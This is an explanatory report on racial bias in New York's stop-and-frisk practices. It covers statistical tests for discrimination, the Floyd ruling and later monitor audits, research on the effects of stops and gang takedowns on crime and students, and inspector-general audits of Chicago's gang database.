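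Economists have proposed ways to make hit rates a valid test for bias. Knowles, Persico and Todd argued in 2001 that people respond to their chance of being searched. If police searched one type of person more, fewer people of that type would carry contraband, until everyone searched was equally likely to have some. The average hit rate would then equal the threshold at which police decide to search. Teenagers on the street probably don't adjust their behavior this precisely. Anwar and Fang instead compared officers of different races. If the officers are unbiased, their search rates and hit rates should rank the groups in the same order. This test can't detect a bias that officers of all races share.

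The threshold test uses the search rate along with the hit rate. For each group in each place, it assumes that people's risks follow a smooth distribution and that officers search everyone above a threshold *t*. Then:

search rate = share of people with risk above *t*

hit rate = average risk among people above *t*

Suppose officers frisk stopped people in group B at twice the rate of those in group A, and the hit rates are equal. Group B may contain more high-risk people, or officers may have a lower threshold for frisking that group. Data from one precinct can't distinguish between these explanations, because each group's frisk rate and hit rate are not enough to determine three unknowns, which are the threshold, the average risk and the spread of risk. The test therefore combines data from many precincts. It assumes that differences in risk between groups and between places follow a common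 pattern, then finds the thresholds that best fit all the rates together.

*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) applied the threshold test to New York's stops. In most precincts, the estimated threshold for frisking Black and Hispanic pedestrians was lower than for white pedestrians. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, also found a lower threshold for searching Black and Hispanic drivers, using state patrol records from outside the city. Estimated thresholds are better evidence of a double standard than raw hit rates, but they depend on an assumption about how risk is distributed, which nobody observes directly.

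Another method estimates each stopped person's chance of having a weapon, then compares frisk rates among people with the same chance. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) developed it because the usual regression controls for everything on the form, which can hide a disparity. Suppose officers frisk everyone in a certain kind of jacket, the jacket has nothing to do with weapons, and mostly Black teenagers wear it. A regression that controls for jackets will find no racial gap, although the practice burdens Black teenagers for no good reason. Controlling only for the chance of having a weapon would reveal the gap. Neither method can account for relevant details that the officer saw but did not record.

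### When the stop itself is biased

Most tests for racial bias in frisks, searches and use of force begin with people whom police have already stopped. In their 2020 paper *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, the political scientists Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo argued that this can hide discrimination if officers are biased in choosing whom to stop.

Suppose officers see 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people who behave alike. In each group, 100 people give strong grounds for a stop, and officers stop them all. Officers also stop 200 Black people on weak grounds that they would ignore in a white person. They use force more readily against Black people in the stops made on strong grounds, but the 200 extra stops are mostly uneventful.

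| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on strong grounds | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 30 | 20 |
| Stops on weak grounds | 200 | 0 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 10 | 0 |
| Force per 100 stops | 13 | 20 |
| Force per 1,000 people seen | 40 | 20 |

Black people are twice as likely to experience force, and they face more of it even when the grounds for the stop are the same. Officers seem to use less force against Black people in the stop records because stops made on weak grounds lower the average for Black people.

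Knox and his coauthors showed that the size of the error depends on how many stops of Black people would not have happened if the person had been white. Researchers can't determine that number from stop records, so the team calculated the range of results that different values would allow. They also reanalyzed NYPD data that the economist Roland Fryer had used to study police use of force and found that the usual method could severely understate discrimination or miss it altogether.

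*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) is more optimistic, arguing that researchers can sometimes test a second decision for bias even when the first was biased. They can do this if the records contain everything relevant that differs between the groups at the time of the second decision, which lets them compare similar cases. In the example, a form that reliably separated strong grounds from weak ones would let them compare 30 uses of force with 20 and find the bias. New York's forms probably don't come close to that standard, since officers write them to justify what they did.

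Another reply is to measure the total racial difference in force. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) does this by multiplying the ratio of force within stops by the ratio of the chances of being stopped. In the example, Black people who are stopped are two-thirds as likely to experience force, but Black people are three times as likely to be stopped, so they are twice as likely to experience force overall. The method does not show how much of the difference arises at each stage.

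The paper's result depends on who is counted as at risk of a stop. It used a national survey of people who had been in vehicles that police stopped, and estimated that Black people were 29.5 times as likely as white people to experience force in New York. That is almost certainly too high, because Black people make up a much larger share of New Yorkers than of Americans. If the reference group is the city's residents instead, the NYCLU's population figures and the rates of force recorded in *Floyd* give a ratio of about 10. That is still very large, but it again has the weaknesses of a population benchmark.

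Better data on people whom officers did not stop would help test for bias. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) proposes using mobility data, which show where people spend time as well as where they live. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) also examines the emergency calls that come before many stops. It found that 62 percent of New York's 34,009 recorded stops from 2018 to 2020 followed 911 calls, so in most cases a member of the public had first reported a person or an incident. The paper still attributed the racial disparity mainly to biased police action.

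### Floyd v. City of New York

Judge Shira Scheindlin had to decide *Floyd* in 2013 without the stop-level model or the threshold test. She heard nine weeks of evidence without a jury. The plaintiffs claimed that police had violated the Fourth Amendment by stopping people without reasonable suspicion and the Fourteenth Amendment by singling out Black and Hispanic people.

Officers took no further action after 88 percent of the 4.4 million stops. They frisked the person in 52 percent of stops and found a weapon in 1.5 percent of those frisks. They used force in 23 percent of stops of Black people and 17 percent of stops of white people. Officers failed to name a specific suspected crime on the forms for 36 percent of stops in 2009, up from 1 percent in 2004.

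Jeffrey Fagan, by then the plaintiffs' expert, compared the number of stops in each area with its racial makeup, crime, police staffing and social conditions. Places with more Black and Hispanic residents had more stops than their crime rates would predict. Within an area, police were more likely to stop Black and Hispanic people than white people, even where crime was low or most residents were white. The odds that a stop would lead to an arrest or summons were 8 percent lower for Black people, which again suggested that police had weaker grounds for stopping them.

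The city's experts, Dennis Smith and Robert Purtell, argued that Fagan had used the wrong benchmark. They compared the race of people stopped with the race of local crime suspects, drawn from victim and witness reports or arrest records. Most of those suspects were Black or Hispanic, so they said most people stopped would naturally be Black or Hispanic too.

Scheindlin rejected this because nearly nine in ten people stopped had apparently done nothing to justify an arrest or summons. She saw no reason to assume that innocent people walking through a neighborhood had the same racial makeup as the criminals there. She preferred Fagan's benchmark, which combined local population and crime rates. It was imperfect too, since the people on a neighborhood's streets are not necessarily its residents, but it could account for heavier policing in high-crime areas without treating everyone there as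 a likely suspect.

The city's argument also helped the plaintiffs prove intent. A racial disparity alone does not violate the Fourteenth Amendment, so the plaintiffs had to show that officers acted at least partly because of race. In a secret recording, a Bronx precinct commander told an officer to stop "the right people", then specified young Black males. The recording and other testimony suggested that police were using the suspect statistics to decide whom to stop. Scheindlin found a "policy of indirect racial profiling", as Denerstein quotes her. Officers have grounds to look for someone who matches the description of a particular robber, but they can't suspect a passerby just because he is the same race as last month's robbers.

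She allowed street stops to continue but ordered new policies, training, supervision and discipline, a form that required officers to explain their suspicion in words, and a trial of body-worn cameras. She also appointed an independent monitor. An appeals court suspended the orders and removed her from the case that October, saying she had compromised the appearance of impartiality. Bill de Blasio became mayor in January 2014, and his administration dropped the city's appeal, so the ruling stood.

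### Stops since the ruling

Recorded stops were already falling before Scheindlin ruled and kept falling for years afterward. They rose again under Mayor Eric Adams, who took office in 2022. The table uses NYCLU counts, with percentages calculated from all recorded stops.

| Year | Recorded stops | Black | Latino | White | No arrest or summons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 685,724 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 88% |
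| 2013 | 191,851 | 55% | 29% | 11% | 88% |
| 2021 | 8,947 | 60% | 27% | 8% | 61% |
| 2022 | 15,102 | 59% | 30% | 7% | 65% |
| 2023 | 16,971 | 59% | 30% | 6% | 68% |
| 2024 | 25,386 | 58% | 30% | 5% | 69% |

The number of Black and Latino people stopped fell sharply, but their combined share of stops rose slightly, from 84 percent in 2011 to 88 percent in 2024. Stops now lead to an arrest or summons much more often than in 2011, which suggests that officers dropped many of the weakest ones. That rate has fallen part of the way back since 2021.

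Police recorded 26,405 stops in 2025, up 4 percent, according to the Red Hook Star-Revue's *A year of data reveals continuing racial disparities in NYPD encounters*. They also recorded more than 2 million lower-level encounters, which a 2024 city law requires them to count. In most of these, an officer can question someone without suspecting a crime, but the person is legally free to leave.

#### Unrecorded stops

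Officers still fail to report many stops. Denerstein's team looks for unreported stops in body-camera video, including video of encounters that officers labeled as something less than a stop. After weighting its sample to reflect the whole city, the team estimated that officers left more than 5,500 stops unreported in 2025, or 18 percent of the total, according to the NYPD Monitor website. The unreported share was 40 percent in 2022.

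Better reporting may account for much of the 68 percent rise in recorded stops between 2022 and 2024. If officers reported 60 percent of their stops in 2022 and 82 percent in 2024, the actual number rose 23 percent, from about 25,000 to 31,000. Both reporting rates come from samples, so the real increase could be larger or smaller, but the official totals probably exaggerate the increase.

#### Unlawful stops

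The monitor's team also reviews a random sample of stop reports and the matching video to judge whether officers had legal grounds. For October to December 2025, it judged 91 percent of stops, 76 percent of frisks and 75 percent of searches lawful, according to *Thirty-Second Report* (Denerstein, 2026). The rate for stops has stayed between 86 and 94 percent since mid-2023, with no clear trend. If the quarterly rates for 2025 apply to all recorded stops, about 2,500 of that year's stops were unlawful.

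Most of the problem comes from stops that officers initiate themselves.

| What led to the stop, late 2025 | Lawful stops | Lawful frisks | Lawful searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 911 or 311 call | 95% | 88% | 84% |
| A victim or witness at the scene | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| The officer's own observation | 83% | 63% | 57% |

The figures for victims and witnesses come from only 31 stops, but the gap between stops prompted by calls and those based on officers' own observations is large and consistent with earlier audits. Supervisors judged only 2 percent of the stops unlawful, compared with the monitor's 9 percent.

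The true rate of lawful stops may be lower. Denerstein's reviewers accept an officer's written account unless the video clearly contradicts it, so a false description of a bulge can make an unlawful stop look lawful. The rates also exclude stops that officers never reported.

Specialized units that look for guns and other crime instead of answering 911 calls were less likely than other officers to stop, frisk and search people lawfully. In 2025, 83 percent of their stops, 69 percent of their frisks and 62 percent of their searches were lawful, according to Denerstein. The rates for other officers were 94, 83 and 79 percent. Starting in March 2023, the department also failed to audit stops by one of these units, the citywide Community Response Team. By late 2025 it was not auditing stops by any of the Community Response Teams, and this lasted until March 2026.

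In the monitor's sample, 91 percent of the people specialized units stopped were Black or Hispanic, close to the 88 percent for all recorded stops in 2024. These units therefore stand out more for the weak legal grounds of their stops than for the race of the people they stop.

#### Testing for bias now

A lawful stop can still be discriminatory if officers enforce the same rule more strictly against one group. Denerstein's tests for this have given mixed results. In 2022, officers searched 45 percent of the Hispanic people they stopped and 36.5 percent of comparable people in the white, Asian and other group. Her team found no meaningful racial differences that year in arrests, summonses, force or the rate at which officers found weapons and other contraband. In 2021, officers found contraband on Black people more often, which Denerstein took as a sign that officers applied a higher threshold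 for searching them.

The NYPD told CBS News that the analysis showed earlier disparities shrinking or disappearing in many categories. That is a fair summary of what happened after recorded stops, but it offers little evidence about whom officers chose to stop. Infra-marginality and the selection problem that Knox and his coauthors described could also make the later comparisons understate bias.

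In a separate court-approved study, ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), retired judges reviewed body-camera video from the spring of 2022 and found 46 percent of self-initiated stops unconstitutional. The researchers also tested whether Black and Hispanic people were more likely than others in similar situations to be stopped unconstitutionally, but the result was inconclusive, according to *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (Denerstein, 2026).

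At the end of 2025, more than 12 years after the ruling, the NYPD was still working on a plan to monitor its own compliance with the Fourteenth Amendment. Under the draft it gave Denerstein that December, a committee would review racial disparities each month and identify the commands responsible. In October 2025 the department hired Sharad Goel, who had helped develop the stop-level model and the threshold test, to advise on the plan. A pilot was due to begin in 2026.

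#### Mamdani and Tisch

Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and kept Adams' police commissioner, Jessica Tisch. The 2025 figures cover Tisch's first full year in charge and predate Mamdani's term. In November 2025, Tisch disbanded one group of specialized units, the Public Safety Teams, and moved some of their officers to the Neighborhood Safety Teams, which do similar work. She has kept those teams and the Community Response Teams, as Lane reported in *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds* (2026).

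In August 2026, advocates and elected officials urged Mamdani to rein in enforcement of minor offenses (Feuerherd, 2026, *Advocates say Mayor Mamdani's NYPD isn't curbing broken-windows policing*). Calls for Tisch's removal had grown among his supporters by October, when he said he had no plans to replace her (Chayes, 2026, *Mayor Zohran Mamdani says there are 'no plans' to remove Jessica Tisch*). Neither dispute shows whether officers are making more or fewer unlawful stops. The monitor did not publish her audit of late 2025 until August 2026, so the published audits do not cover the first months of Mamdani's term.

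## What intensive stops and gang raids did to crime and to residents

Mayor Michael Bloomberg defended the racial imbalance in New York's stops by arguing that fewer stops would mean far more crimes against Black and Latino residents, in remarks that Tebes and Fagan quote in *Stopped by the Police* (2022). Even if officers were biased, the stops might still have prevented crime. Researchers have tested his claim by comparing places with heavy enforcement to similar places with less. Police never assigned stops or raids at random, so each result's reliability depends on how well the places were matched.

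### Extra officers and extra stops

In January 2003 the NYPD began sending most of its academy graduates, about 1,500 officers at first, to small high-crime areas called impact zones. Supervisors encouraged the rookies to stop people and enforce laws against minor offenses. The program, Operation Impact, lasted until 2015, and police redrew the zones about every six months.

In *The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests*, MacDonald, Fagan and Geller (2016) used 8,091 small census areas to compare the zones with other parts of the same precincts in the same months. They called the design difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in places without a program from the change over the same period in places with one.

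| Recorded by police, 2004–2012 | Estimated change in impact zones |
|---|---|
| All reported crimes | −12% |
| Burglary | −46% |
| Robbery | −15% |
| Weapons offenses | +37% |
| All arrests | +53% |

Weapons offenses rose because officers were finding more weapons, mostly knives. The change in total crime therefore reflects both the crimes that the extra officers deterred and those they discovered, and it may understate the drop in crimes with victims. Reported crime also fell by 7 percent in neighboring areas, but robberies there rose by 5 percent, so some robbers may have moved a few streets over.

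Police picked the zones because crime was high, and crime often falls after a bad spell whatever police do. When MacDonald and colleagues accounted for the months just before and after each zone began, the estimated drop shrank to 10 percent. A more serious weakness is that their main model doesn't adjust for each area's usual level of crime, so it partly compares zones with different blocks instead of with their own past. When the researchers made that adjustment, the drop in total crime became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant, though robbery, assault and burglary still fell.

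They preferred the original model because areas in the same precinct became zones together, and the alternative treated them as independent. That objection mainly casts doubt on the alternative's precision, so the true drop in total crime was probably less than 12 percent. Serious crime does seem to have fallen somewhat. Using census tracts and adjusting for earlier trends, Tebes and Fagan estimated that felonies and violent misdemeanors were down 8 percent by a zone's third year.

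MacDonald and colleagues then asked how much of the drop came from stops. They sorted stops by the boxes officers had ticked on the form. They called a stop "probable cause" if the officer reported signs of a drug deal or a violent crime, or someone casing a target, and "general suspicion" if the officer reported only vaguer grounds, such as furtive movements or a bulge. A ticked box does not prove that an officer had legal probable cause.

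More probable-cause stops were associated with less crime, but the effect was tiny. Making 100 such stops in a month would prevent an estimated three crimes in an area that normally had five. Officers made about four a month in each area, enough to prevent roughly one crime every five months. General-suspicion stops were 50 percent more common than probable-cause stops and had no consistent relationship with crime. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between zones and other places, because officers decide how many stops to make and may make more when crime is rising.

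### What happened when stops collapsed

Gun violence in New York fell by more than half between 2011 and the pandemic, while national homicide rates stayed roughly flat, as the criminologist Aaron Chalfin recounts in *How a focused approach to policing made New York safer* (2022). Bloomberg and his police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, had warned that the city would become more dangerous without mass stops.

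The surge they predicted did not happen, but the citywide trend can't show that stops had no effect, because other changes could have reduced violence by more than the loss of stops increased it. Butts and Delgado (2020) list several candidates in *Reducing Gun Violence in New York City*. Cure Violence, a program that uses outreach workers to defuse disputes, came to the city in 2010 and was operating in 24 areas by 2019. A separate city safety plan started in 2014 and eventually covered 15 public housing communities.

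Tebes and Fagan compared neighborhoods that had similar crime but different numbers of stops before April 2012, when police began cutting back. One group had about twice as many stops as the other, so it lost about twice as many when stops fell by 95 percent citywide. If stops had been preventing serious crime, crime should have risen more in that group. Over five years, felonies and violent misdemeanors did not rise more there, and the estimate ruled out a relative increase of more than 1.5 percent. Shootings and killings showed no relative increase either. Recorded minor offenses fell faster where stops fell faster, and the drop in arrests from stops accounted for all of the difference.

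Operation Impact continued for three years after the cutback in stops began, so the number of officers patrolling high-crime areas changed much less than the number of stops. Tebes and Fagan concluded that officers' presence deters serious crime and that stops add almost nothing to that effect.

The design measures only the effect of the extra stops in the more heavily policed group. If the first few stops on a block each month deter people from carrying guns and the rest do nothing, both groups would have lost that benefit equally and the comparison would not show it. The extra stops may also have been less productive than average. Before the cutback, 10.1 percent of stops in the more heavily policed group led to an arrest or turned up weapons or drugs, compared with 11.7 percent in the other group.

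Jeffrey Fagan, who worked on both studies, was the plaintiffs' expert in *Floyd*, so it is useful that two economists reached a similar answer using a different method. Bacher-Hicks and de la Campa (2022), in *The Impact of New York City's Stop and Frisk Program on Crime*, used the NYPD's practice of moving commanders between precincts. Some commanders favored stops more than others, so a new commander could change the number of stops for reasons unrelated to local crime. They found no effect on felony crime, according to Chalkbeat's *Stop-and-frisk under Michael Bloomberg led more black students to drop out* (2020). But a commander who favors stops may also change patrols or investigations, and those changes could hide an effect of the stops.

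The stronger claim that *less* proactive policing makes people safer has not held up as well. A 2017 analysis of an NYPD slowdown supported it, but Chalfin and others tried to replicate the result and traced it to a faulty research design, according to Omnia's *Good Cop, Bad Cop*.

### What heavy policing cost students

Tebes and Fagan estimate that officers in New York's higher-crime neighborhoods recorded about 7.5 stops a year for every Black male resident aged 14 to 18, compared with 2.8 for every Hispanic male resident and 0.4 for every other male resident of that age. Some of the people stopped lived elsewhere, so these rates don't measure exactly how often local teenagers were stopped.

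In *Aggressive Policing and the Educational Performance of Minority Youth*, Legewie and Fagan (2018) used school records for more than 250,000 students aged 9 to 15. They compared changes in test scores in neighborhoods where an impact zone began or ended with changes in neighborhoods that were impact zones at other times. Their models adjusted for recent crime, and some also compared each student's scores with that student's earlier ones.

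Living in a zone lowered the scores of Black boys, substantially between ages 13 and 15. The researchers found no clear effect on Black girls or Hispanic students. They thought the harm to older Black boys was enough to cancel the gains from some costly education programs, according to the American Sociological Association's *"Broken Windows," Lower Grades*. Attendance also fell, possibly because some students had come to distrust official institutions and were avoiding school.

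The effect appeared in the group that police stopped most, which makes police contact a more likely cause than a general decline in the neighborhood. But zones brought more summonses and minor arrests as well as more stops, so the effect can't be attributed to stops alone. The result also depends on which places are compared. Legewie and Fagan considered using other high-crime neighborhoods, but test scores there and in the zones were already diverging before the zones began. They instead compared zones only with earlier and later zones, assuming that scores in all of them would otherwise have followed the same path.

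Bacher-Hicks and de la Campa also applied their commander method to schooling, in *Social Costs of Proactive Policing*. They concluded that commanders who increased stops caused more Black students to drop out. *Long Term Exposure to Neighborhood Policing*, a later article in *Demography*, summarizes the results as lower graduation rates for Black students and possibly higher ones for white students. Schools also had fewer disciplinary incidents, although students in schools with many Black students reported feeling less safe, according to Chalkbeat. As with crime, the estimates reflect everything a commander changed, not only stops.

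Tebes and Fagan used the collapse in stops to study the effect of reducing them. They compared high schools whose students lived in heavily stopped neighborhoods with schools whose students had seen fewer stops. After the cutback, about 660 fewer students a year left high school early, more than 90 percent of them Black or Hispanic. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since the estimated annual drop in the most exposed schools ranged from 0.36 to 1.66 percentage points depending on how the researchers set up the model.

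None of these school estimates is conclusive on its own, but they use three different sources of variation and all show harm to Black students. Researchers have found no measurable reduction in serious crime from most stops that could offset that harm.

### Gang takedowns

As street stops declined, the NYPD put more effort into gang cases. In 2012 Kelly announced Operation Crew Cut, which doubled the gang unit from 150 officers to 300 and focused on loosely organized groups of teenagers, many of whom identified with the block where they lived, according to *Gang Takedowns in the De Blasio Era* (2019). The operation became best known for takedowns, coordinated raids in which police arrest many alleged members of a group at once and prosecutors charge them with conspiracy. Police made 1,429 arrests in 117 takedowns between April 2016 and April 2018, according to WNYC's *Takedown in the Bronx*.

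Chalfin, LaForest and Kaplan studied gang takedowns at 73 public housing communities in *Can Precision Policing Reduce Gun Violence?* (2021). They compared crime before and after each community's first major raid with crime in other large housing communities. Shootings and homicides fell by about a third in the first year, but the effect faded after about 18 months. Robberies and thefts did not fall, which Chalfin attributes to gangs playing a larger role in gun violence than in other crime.

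Low-level arrests did not rise after the raids, and drug arrests may have fallen, so the drop in shootings doesn't seem to have come from a return to mass enforcement. The researchers calculated that the raids explained nearly a quarter of the decline in gun violence in the city's public housing over eight years.

The main threat to the study is that police may have raided gangs when violence was about to fall anyway, since they chose gangs for their violence and feuds can end without a raid. Two facts make this less likely to explain the whole result. Before the raids, recent crime trends in the targeted communities resembled those in the comparison communities. The investigations could also take years, so the date of a raid depended partly on when detectives finished building a case. Police spent nearly three years on an investigation that ended with 48 indictments in West Harlem in 2021.

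Other anti-violence programs are harder to rule out. In *Do Cure Violence Programs Reduce Gun Violence?*, Avram, Koepcke and colleagues (2024) linked the Cure Violence program to 14 percent fewer shootings in New York. If the city tended to start such programs in the same communities soon after a raid, the takedown estimate would include some of their effect. But CEBCP's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix* reports that a gang operation elsewhere reduced violence by 22 percent in the gang's area, which makes the takedown finding more plausible.

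### Who was arrested in the Bronx

Before dawn on April 27, 2016, nearly 700 officers raided Eastchester Gardens, a public housing complex in the Bronx, and the streets around it. Federal prosecutors had charged 120 people in two indictments aimed at two rival gangs. Police and prosecutors described the targets of such takedowns as "the worst of the worst". Howell and Bustamante (2019), in *Report on the Bronx 120 Mass "Gang" Prosecution*, used court records to check whether that description fit the people charged.

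| How prosecutors described the defendant | Defendants |
|---|---|
| Gang member, not disputed | 52 |
| Gang member, disputed by the defendant | 4 |
| "Associated with" a gang | 17 |
| Not a member | 34 |
| No clear statement | 13 |

Prosecutors alleged that 56 of the 120, or 47 percent, were members of the two gangs. At one defendant's trial, they explained that being "associated with" a gang did not mean being a member. Their evidence of his association was that he sold marijuana in the gang's territory with its permission.

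Conspiracy law makes such broad cases possible. Prosecutors have to prove that a defendant joined an agreement to commit crimes and that someone in the group acted on it. They do not have to show that the defendant was present at a particular crime or even knew about it, and they can use evidence of what other members did.

By April 2019, 111 of the defendants had felony convictions and two had misdemeanor convictions. Prosecutors had dropped three cases, and four were unfinished. Sixty-nine people were convicted of racketeering conspiracy, a charge Congress created to fight organized crime, and 34 of conspiracy to sell drugs. For 35 defendants, the most serious conduct behind those charges was selling marijuana, and for 33 it was selling other drugs. Only about a third of the convictions were based on violence or guns. Prosecutors eventually accused six people of four of the five murders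 mentioned in the indictments. State authorities were already prosecuting three of the six before the raid.

Nearly half the defendants had faced an earlier prosecution for the same conduct. One man, whom Howell and Bustamante call N.B., had committed two robberies as a teenager. A state judge spared him a criminal record, and he completed a demanding rehabilitation program and later found work. Five years later, he pleaded guilty to racketeering based on the same robberies, and a federal judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

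Howell and Bustamante found that, before any conviction, judges held 101 of the 120 defendants without bail and put 15 of the other 19 under house arrest. Twenty-two people later received sentences of time served, which averaged about six months.

The conviction figures may understate what some defendants did, because nearly all the cases ended in pleas. A plea to selling drugs can leave out a shooting that prosecutors could not prove or agreed to drop. Full criminal histories were in sealed reports, and evidence was under protective orders. The membership figures are more reliable because prosecutors themselves said that 51 of the non-members did not belong to the gangs. But someone who doesn't belong to a gang can still be violent. The case was also unusually large, since takedowns citywide averaged about 12 arrests each.

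The Bronx records and the takedown study are compatible. The study measures how shootings changed after a whole raid, so it can't show which arrests reduced them. Shootings might fall because police removed a handful of shooters, in which case arresting dozens of marijuana sellers did harm without improving safety. A broad raid might also frighten people who were not arrested, in which case a narrower one would reduce shootings less. To test these explanations, researchers would need to compare large and small raids and count how many of the people arrested had a record of shootings. They would also need to follow the defendants, since Chalfin acknowledges that nobody knows how takedowns affect them in the long run.

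### What the raids can show about gang intelligence

The NYPD argues that its gang database helps officers prevent retaliation after a gang shooting. Commissioner Tisch called it "a tool that has helped us" at a news conference with Mayor Mamdani, Newsday reported.

The criminologist Anthony Braga makes this case most fully in *Gang Databases Are Crucial to Shooting Reduction Efforts* (2026). He cites an estimate that gang members are involved in more than 65 percent of the city's shootings, as victims, shooters or both. He argues that knowing who belongs to which group helps police work out who might be shot next and who might retaliate. Without this information, he adds, officers might stop young men of color more indiscriminately.

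Braga cites the takedown study as evidence that focusing on a small number of violent people works. The study reasonably supports that claim, but it did not test the database. For most of the period, police could use the database in communities with and without raids, so comparing the two groups reveals nothing about what would have happened without it. Detectives also built these cases from wiretaps, social media, informants and undercover drug purchases, which they could have used without a permanent list of names.

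The study also tests the department's argument only indirectly. It examines takedowns, which can follow years of investigation, while the argument is about where to send officers in the hours and days after a shooting. A direct test would compare how often retaliation followed shootings where officers had gang information about the victim with how often it followed similar shootings where they did not.

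Arrests of people already in the database are not much better as evidence. The Marshall Project's *Why New York's 'Precision Policing' Raises Civil Rights Concerns* (2026) reports that in 2026 police presented the arrest of 12 men, all of them already listed, as an example of precision policing. Those arrests are consistent with a useful list, but judging its accuracy would also require knowing how many listed people had done nothing similar, and whether detectives would have found the 12 without it.

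Braga notes that the NYPD credits its deployments after gang shootings for the record low of 688 shooting incidents in 2025. By then the gang database had shrunk by nearly half, so the department evidently didn't need all the old entries to reach that record. The remaining entries could still be valuable, especially if the department had mostly removed people who were no longer active.

The newest research on related methods comes from Baltimore, where police and their partners combined enforcement with services for people in violent groups, an approach called focused deterrence. Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues estimated in *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale* that citywide homicides were about 25 percent lower than trends in other large cities would have predicted. They found no single mechanism that explained most of the decline. Their results support concentrating on violent groups but do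 not measure the separate effect of a gang database.

Braga concedes that he knows of no academic research on whether abolishing a gang database would increase or reduce the policing of young people of color. He offers an analogy from hiring. After some places barred employers from asking about criminal records, the gap in callbacks between white and Black applicants grew from 7 percent to 43 percent, apparently because employers relied on race instead. The analogy is loose, because police without a gang database would still have arrest records, case files and informants.

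## What official audits found in the two gang databases

A gang database can mislead detectives if it includes people who don't belong in it. Inspectors general in both cities have examined how officers added names, what evidence they recorded and whether anyone reviewed the entries later. They worked mainly from police forms and policies, so they could identify entries with no stated reason and reviews that were late, but neither office tried to determine who was actually in a gang.

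### Chicago's 134,242 names

Chicago police never had a single gang database, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Chicago Police Department's "Gang Database"* (2019). The Chicago Reporter wrote that they kept gang information in at least 18 forms, records and computer systems, and that even department officials were unsure where all of it was.

The inspector general focused on Gang Arrest Cards, electronic forms that officers filled out when they arrested someone they believed was in a gang. The department considered these cards its best-verified gang data, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That CPD Has Made Minimal Progress*. Over about 20 years, officers used them to label 134,242 people as gang members. The total across all the systems was probably higher, because officers could also record a gang label during a street stop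 without an arrest, according to Route Fifty's *Chicago's inspector general finds the city's gang database is riddled with errors* (2019).

Many of the cards were incomplete. The Daily Line (2019) reported that 11.3 percent of the people had no gang listed and 11.7 percent had no reason listed for the label, more than 15,000 people in each case. Without a recorded reason, anyone who read the entry later could not tell whether the officer had good grounds for the label.

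Other errors were stranger but less important. The records gave 90 people birth dates before 1901, according to StateScoop's *Chicago Police's 'gang database' is disorganized and inaccurate, report finds*, and gave more than 900 people more than one gender, according to Route Fifty. ProPublica found two people listed as 132 years old in the data it obtained. Most of these are probably typing errors or placeholder dates. They affect less than 1 percent of entries, and a wrong birth date does not make a gang label wrong. But simple software could have caught them, which suggests that nobody routinely checked the data.

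StateScoop reported that police recorded about 80 percent of the people as having stated their own gang affiliation. If officers recorded those statements accurately, most of the labels may have been right on the day of the arrest. But a card contains only the officer's account of what someone said. If a man told an officer which gang controlled his block, the officer could have recorded him as a member, and he would not have known to object.

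The labels also had no expiration date. The youngest person police had labeled was 9 when labeled and had been in the records for 19 years, according to WTTW News' *Police Oversight Board Votes to Permanently Scrap New Chicago Gang Database* (2023). The oldest was 75 and had been there for 10 years. Police officers told the inspector general's office that gang information often became inaccurate as soon as they documented it.

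#### Who was on the cards

Black and Latino people made up 95 percent of those on the cards. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds a Lack of Controls and Procedural Fairness Protections* reports that Black and Latino males made up 91.3 percent, and that 13 of the city's 77 community areas produced more than half of the cards. Police labeled Black and Latino people at both younger and older ages than white people, and issued more cards per person for them.

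These figures can't show how much of the imbalance came from the labeling itself. Officers filled out a card only after making an arrest, so people arrested more often had more chances to be labeled. A better test would take people arrested on similar charges in the same area and compare, by race, the share of arrests that produced a card. Even that would not be conclusive, because gang membership may differ between groups and nobody has an independent count of it.

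#### Outside access and the lack of an appeal

More than 500 outside agencies, including immigration authorities, had access to the gang information, and the department had no agreements with them about how they could use it. Outside agencies made over 35 percent of the gang queries, according to The Chicago Reporter.

That share may be unreliable because the department's access log was flawed. The log listed Chicago Public Schools as the third most frequent user of the gang data, but school officials said they did not use it. A police spokesman told The Daily Line that the log mixed gang queries with other lookups, such as views of school safety plans. The department therefore could not say with confidence which agencies had looked at gang labels.

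Police did not tell people they had been labeled and gave them no way to contest the label. The department had no regular process for reviewing or deleting old labels, and its staff had no internal way to correct a label they knew was wrong. The Chicago Reporter wrote that only a court order could get a label corrected.

The inspector general's office made 30 recommendations, 27 of them to the police. It asked the department to require evidence for each gang label, notify the people labeled, create an appeal process and delete outdated entries. It also asked police to work with people outside the department to evaluate whether collecting gang information reduced violence. The department agreed with most of the recommendations but refused that public evaluation, according to Route Fifty. Superintendent Eddie Johnson replied that gang information was "a vital part of CPD's anti-violence efforts".

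Tarm (2019) reported that Inspector General Joseph Ferguson took no position on whether the city should abolish the database. His office criticized police for deciding it was essential before hearing from the communities it affected.

### Chicago's replacement system and the 2023 vote

The department responded to the audit with plans for a new database, the Criminal Enterprise Information System. It published draft rules in April 2019 and received 421 public comments. But it gave no date for finishing the system and said all existing gang data would remain intact.

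Two years later the new system was still not working, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Inquiry on CPD's "Gang Database"* (2021). The department had no clear timeline, had not put anyone clearly in charge and was still using the old records. It had also not explained how the new database would stay more accurate than the old one, or what specific purpose it would serve. A deputy chief told aldermen that July that police needed a list of gang affiliations to prevent retaliation, but a list can serve that purpose only if officers keep it up to date.

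The public also had outdated information about the plan. A draft from February 2020 allowed district officers to add someone only while completing an arrest report. In July 2020 the department removed that limit in a new draft, which would have let officers add people they had not arrested. The department left the February draft on its website for another eight months, although several members of the public had objected to labeling people who had committed no crime.

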